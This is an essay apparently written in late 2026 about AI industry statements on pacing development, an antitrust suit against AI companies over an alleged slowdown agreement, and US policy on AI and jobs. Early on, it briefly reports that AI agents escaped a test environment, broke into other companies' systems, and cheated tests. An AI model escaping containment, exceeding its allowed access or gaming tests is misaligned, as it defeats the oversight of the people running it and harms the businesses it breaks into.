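A company might want a rule that slows every developer and still refuse to slow down alone. Suppose two developers expect to earn $4 billion each if both race and $6 billion each if both slow down, because racing makes an expensive accident more likely. If only one slows down, it earns $1 billion and its rival earns $8 billion. Each developer earns more by racing, whatever the other does. But both would earn more under a rule that slowed them equally, so they can sincerely support the rule while they continue to race.

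Recent events had made such a rule more attractive. A week before the statement, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into other companies' systems. The US government was also intervening without clear rules. Nolan reports that it had forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks and OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Such companies might well prefer an agreed international procedure to unpredictable government orders.

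No frontier AI developer appears to have endorsed "We Must Act Now". The game may help to explain why, because in the example developers gain from a slowdown that applies to everyone but lose from a tax on AI profits, even if they all pay it. A company that endorsed the economic statement would also have accepted its call to steer AI towards complementing people, and critics could then quote that call against any of the company's products that replaced people.

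A simpler explanation is that nobody asked OpenAI or Anthropic to endorse the statement. The organisers wanted economists and other individuals to sign, and both companies had already published more detailed proposals of their own. The lack of an endorsement therefore doesn't show that either company disagreed with the statement, but it leaves legislators with no company promise to enforce.

*Pacing the Frontier* made a request specific enough for a politician to adopt. On 4 August, Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, announced his support, citing the number of employees who had signed (Rep. Josh Gottheimer's office, *STATEMENT*, 2026). This clearly links a staff statement to a public official. But Gottheimer also cited recent break-ins by AI agents as a reason for clear, mandatory rules, so he may have used the signatures as a convenient way to express a view he already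 held.

In September, legislators from New York, Illinois and California who had sponsored AI safety laws issued a joint statement. New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) opens with the race between companies and with AI agents that had cheated tests and hacked businesses. The legislators went further by asking frontier AI developers to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" at once, with outside verification, according to the California State Senate. John Schulman of Thinking Machines had suggested something similar in July, when he commented on the staff statement that companies should start designing such mechanisms before the government got involved. Unlike a petition to Washington, an agreement of this kind creates a legal problem.

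### The antitrust suit

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate on slowing down. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with his proposals the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers across the country.

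The plaintiffs say the companies agreed to make slower progress than they would if they competed, which would make subscriptions less valuable. They say they do not object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Their suit therefore challenges an alleged agreement among the companies' leaders, not the actions of employees who signed a petition.

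Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. The legal publication Lawfare explains that courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing, as illegal regardless of any benefits. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Lawfare considers an agreement between AI companies to pause development a hard case.

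The Supreme Court held in *Noerr* (1961) that the Sherman Act did not forbid railroads from campaigning together for laws that would hurt trucking companies. The legal text *What Encompasses Petitioning?* explains that courts generally protect joint petitions by competitors, but not every act intended to influence the government.

In 1983, for example, private lawyers in Washington, D.C., jointly refused new court-appointed cases until the city raised their fees. Like the railroads, they wanted legislation, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1990 that their boycott was illegal. The lawyers had restricted competition themselves to pressure the government, whereas the railroads had asked the government to restrict it.

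If Congress ordered every AI developer to slow down, subscribers might get worse products as a result of the law. If the companies instead agreed among themselves to slow down until Congress acted, their position would be closer to the lawyers'. Signing *Pacing the Frontier* or "We Must Act Now" carries little antitrust risk, because the signatories asked others to act and did not agree to hold back any product.

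In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by saying that low bids led to unsafe buildings, and the Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was dangerous. AI companies might make a similar argument, that slowing down would prevent disasters. An agreement to delay all AI products would be much more like the engineers' ban than a narrow agreement to share test results, which would be easier to defend because it could make the products better.

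The plaintiffs have to show that an agreement existed, which is difficult because several executives can praise the same essay without agreeing to do anything. Amodei had written that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations, which suggests he knew the limits of the law. Altman's reply helps the plaintiffs more, because he said OpenAI need not wait for an exemption or legislation "to begin the work of providing this confidence", but he did not say this work meant slowing down. Subscribers would also struggle to prove that their service had worsened in the six days before they sued.

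No court appears to have ruled on the suit by early December 2026, but it could discourage cooperation even if it fails. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the law is so unclear that companies' lawyers won't let researchers contact counterparts at rival firms about security, and that long legal reviews deter researchers from asking. Pausing would be even harder. Lawfare cites Anthropic's view that a pause would require several well-resourced companies in different countries to stop under the same conditions and check that the others had stopped. The companies could hardly arrange this without talking to each other.

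The state legislators' support for a pacing framework would not protect the companies from federal antitrust law. States can shield private agreements from that law only through a clear state policy and active state supervision, and a joint statement by a few legislators provides neither. Using a private standards body would not remove the antitrust risk either. In *Allied Tube* (1988), the Supreme Court let a maker of plastic pipe sue steel producers who had packed a private association's meeting to vote against its product, even though many governments routinely adopted the association's code.

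The same law complicates the February letter, in which employees asked Google and OpenAI to "stand together" in refusing the Pentagon's terms. Each company was free to refuse on its own, but if they had promised each other to refuse, the government might have accused them of a boycott. They could have replied that their motive was moral rather than commercial. The employees may not have considered this risk.

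Antitrust law is also an obstacle to private action on jobs. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to hold back call-centre agents for two years so that workers could retrain, their customers would lose a cheaper service, and the companies would be restricting competition to achieve a social goal. Anthropic avoids this problem in its economic framework by asking for public rules that apply to every firm. A company that says it can't slow job displacement alone therefore has a reasonable point, but it could still lobby for a law that slows everyone.

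### What governments had already done about AI and jobs

Governments had begun most of their known work on AI and jobs before "We Must Act Now" appeared. The table lists the main American steps on jobs and two later steps on the pace of AI development.

| Date | Action | Relation to "We Must Act Now" |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | President Trump orders officials to plan a national wealth fund | 17 months earlier |
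| July 2025 | The White House's AI plan asks statistical agencies to study AI's effect on work | A year earlier |
| November 2025 | Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley propose that large companies report AI's effects on their jobs | Eight months earlier |
| 11 March 2026 | Warner introduces the Economy of the Future Commission Act | Four months earlier |
| 2 July 2026 | The press reports talks about a government stake in OpenAI | 11 days earlier |
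| 14 July 2026 | House Democrats discuss AI and jobs in a closed session | A day later, but presumably planned before |
| 4 August 2026 | Gottheimer supports a staff statement | Later, but he cites "Pacing the Frontier" |
| 3 September 2026 | State legislators ask AI companies to agree on pacing | Later, but about safety and not jobs |

The Economy of the Future Commission Act comes closest to meeting the signatories' request for better understanding. It would create a bipartisan commission to study AI's effects on jobs, tax revenue, education and retraining, and to recommend laws, according to Congress.wiki (2026). The commission would publish interim and final reports and then close. Its budget would be $5.25 million, while Anthropic has promised $200 million for economic research.

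Unlike Anthropic's research fund, the commission could subpoena evidence. It could demand an AI developer's unpublished studies of job displacement, including papers that an in-house economist cannot safely give to a senator. But the bill would exempt the commission's records from freedom of information requests, so outside economists might see only what it chose to publish. Congress.wiki warns that the threat of subpoenas could make businesses less willing to cooperate. This would be a small loss, since the companies already decide for themselves what to release.

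The bill made no recorded progress in the two months after Warner introduced it. "We Must Act Now" can't have inspired the bill, and nothing suggests that it helped to revive it, though in principle it could have.

Work on labour statistics also began before the statement. Under the Warner and Hawley bill, large companies would tell the Labor Department every quarter how many people they had dismissed because of AI and how many jobs they had left unfilled. Counting unfilled jobs is useful because the payroll data point to weaker hiring rather than mass dismissals. Companies could still misstate their reasons, however. Senators from both parties had therefore already asked for better data when Erik Brynjolfsson called for it at the statement's launch.

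On the day "We Must Act Now" launched, Platformer reported that a wealth fund paid for by AI companies already had bipartisan support. Trump, Bernie Sanders and OpenAI had all taken up some version of the idea by then. "We Must Act Now" does not mention a fund, and its signatories disagree about much smaller questions, so it seems unlikely to have affected the details of these proposals.

The sequence counts against any claim that the signatories put AI and jobs on the political agenda, but they may still have had some effect. A legislative aide may have read the statement and given a stalled bill more attention without anyone outside the office knowing. If economists and policymakers took disruption more seriously, as Brynjolfsson said he wanted, that would also leave few traces in a legislative record. Without evidence of such effects, though, there is little reason to credit the statement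 with them.

"We Must Act Now" was also less likely to have a visible effect because it was vague. Gottheimer could support *Pacing the Frontier* in one sentence, but a representative who supported "We Must Act Now" would still have to choose between wage insurance, better statistics and a tax on capital, and could expect some signatories to oppose the choice.

Less than five months have passed since the launch, and members of Congress spent much of that time campaigning. California took almost 16 months after "A Right to Warn" to pass SB 53, even though it had a similar bill to build on. The lack of new federal law by December 2026 is therefore weak evidence that the statement failed, and somewhat stronger evidence that politicians did not treat the subject as urgent.

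### After the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January expires, so the sponsors of the commission and the reporting rule would have to reintroduce their bills. Many senior Democrats had seen no advantage in proposing a frontier AI law before the new Congress, so there may soon be more proposals.

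President Trump can veto any of these bills, and Congress needs a two-thirds vote in both houses to override him. Fortune reports that he has rejected calls to regulate AI and described efforts to limit it as part of a "conspiracy". His opposition would probably block a tax on AI profits or a rule that slowed the replacement of workers.

The commission and the plans to improve statistics have a better chance, because they have Republican sponsors, cost little and don't restrict any company. The prospects for a wealth fund are harder to predict. Trump has shown interest in one, but Democrats may object if the government becomes a shareholder in companies it is supposed to regulate, or if the money goes mainly to children's accounts rather than to displaced workers.

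The new majority can also act without the president, using House and Senate committees to hold hearings, call the statement's signatories as witnesses and subpoena companies' internal research on jobs. Testimony from Ronnie Chatterji or Peter McCrory would be more useful than either economist's signature, because legislators could ask what their companies' data show and which policies they support.

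The new bills may also provide better evidence of the statement's influence. If Warner reintroduces the commission bill with its March 2026 text unchanged, "We Must Act Now" will have had no visible effect on it. The signatories could reasonably claim to have changed the bill if he or another sponsor adds a duty to study how government could steer AI towards complementing workers, and cites the statement in the bill's findings.
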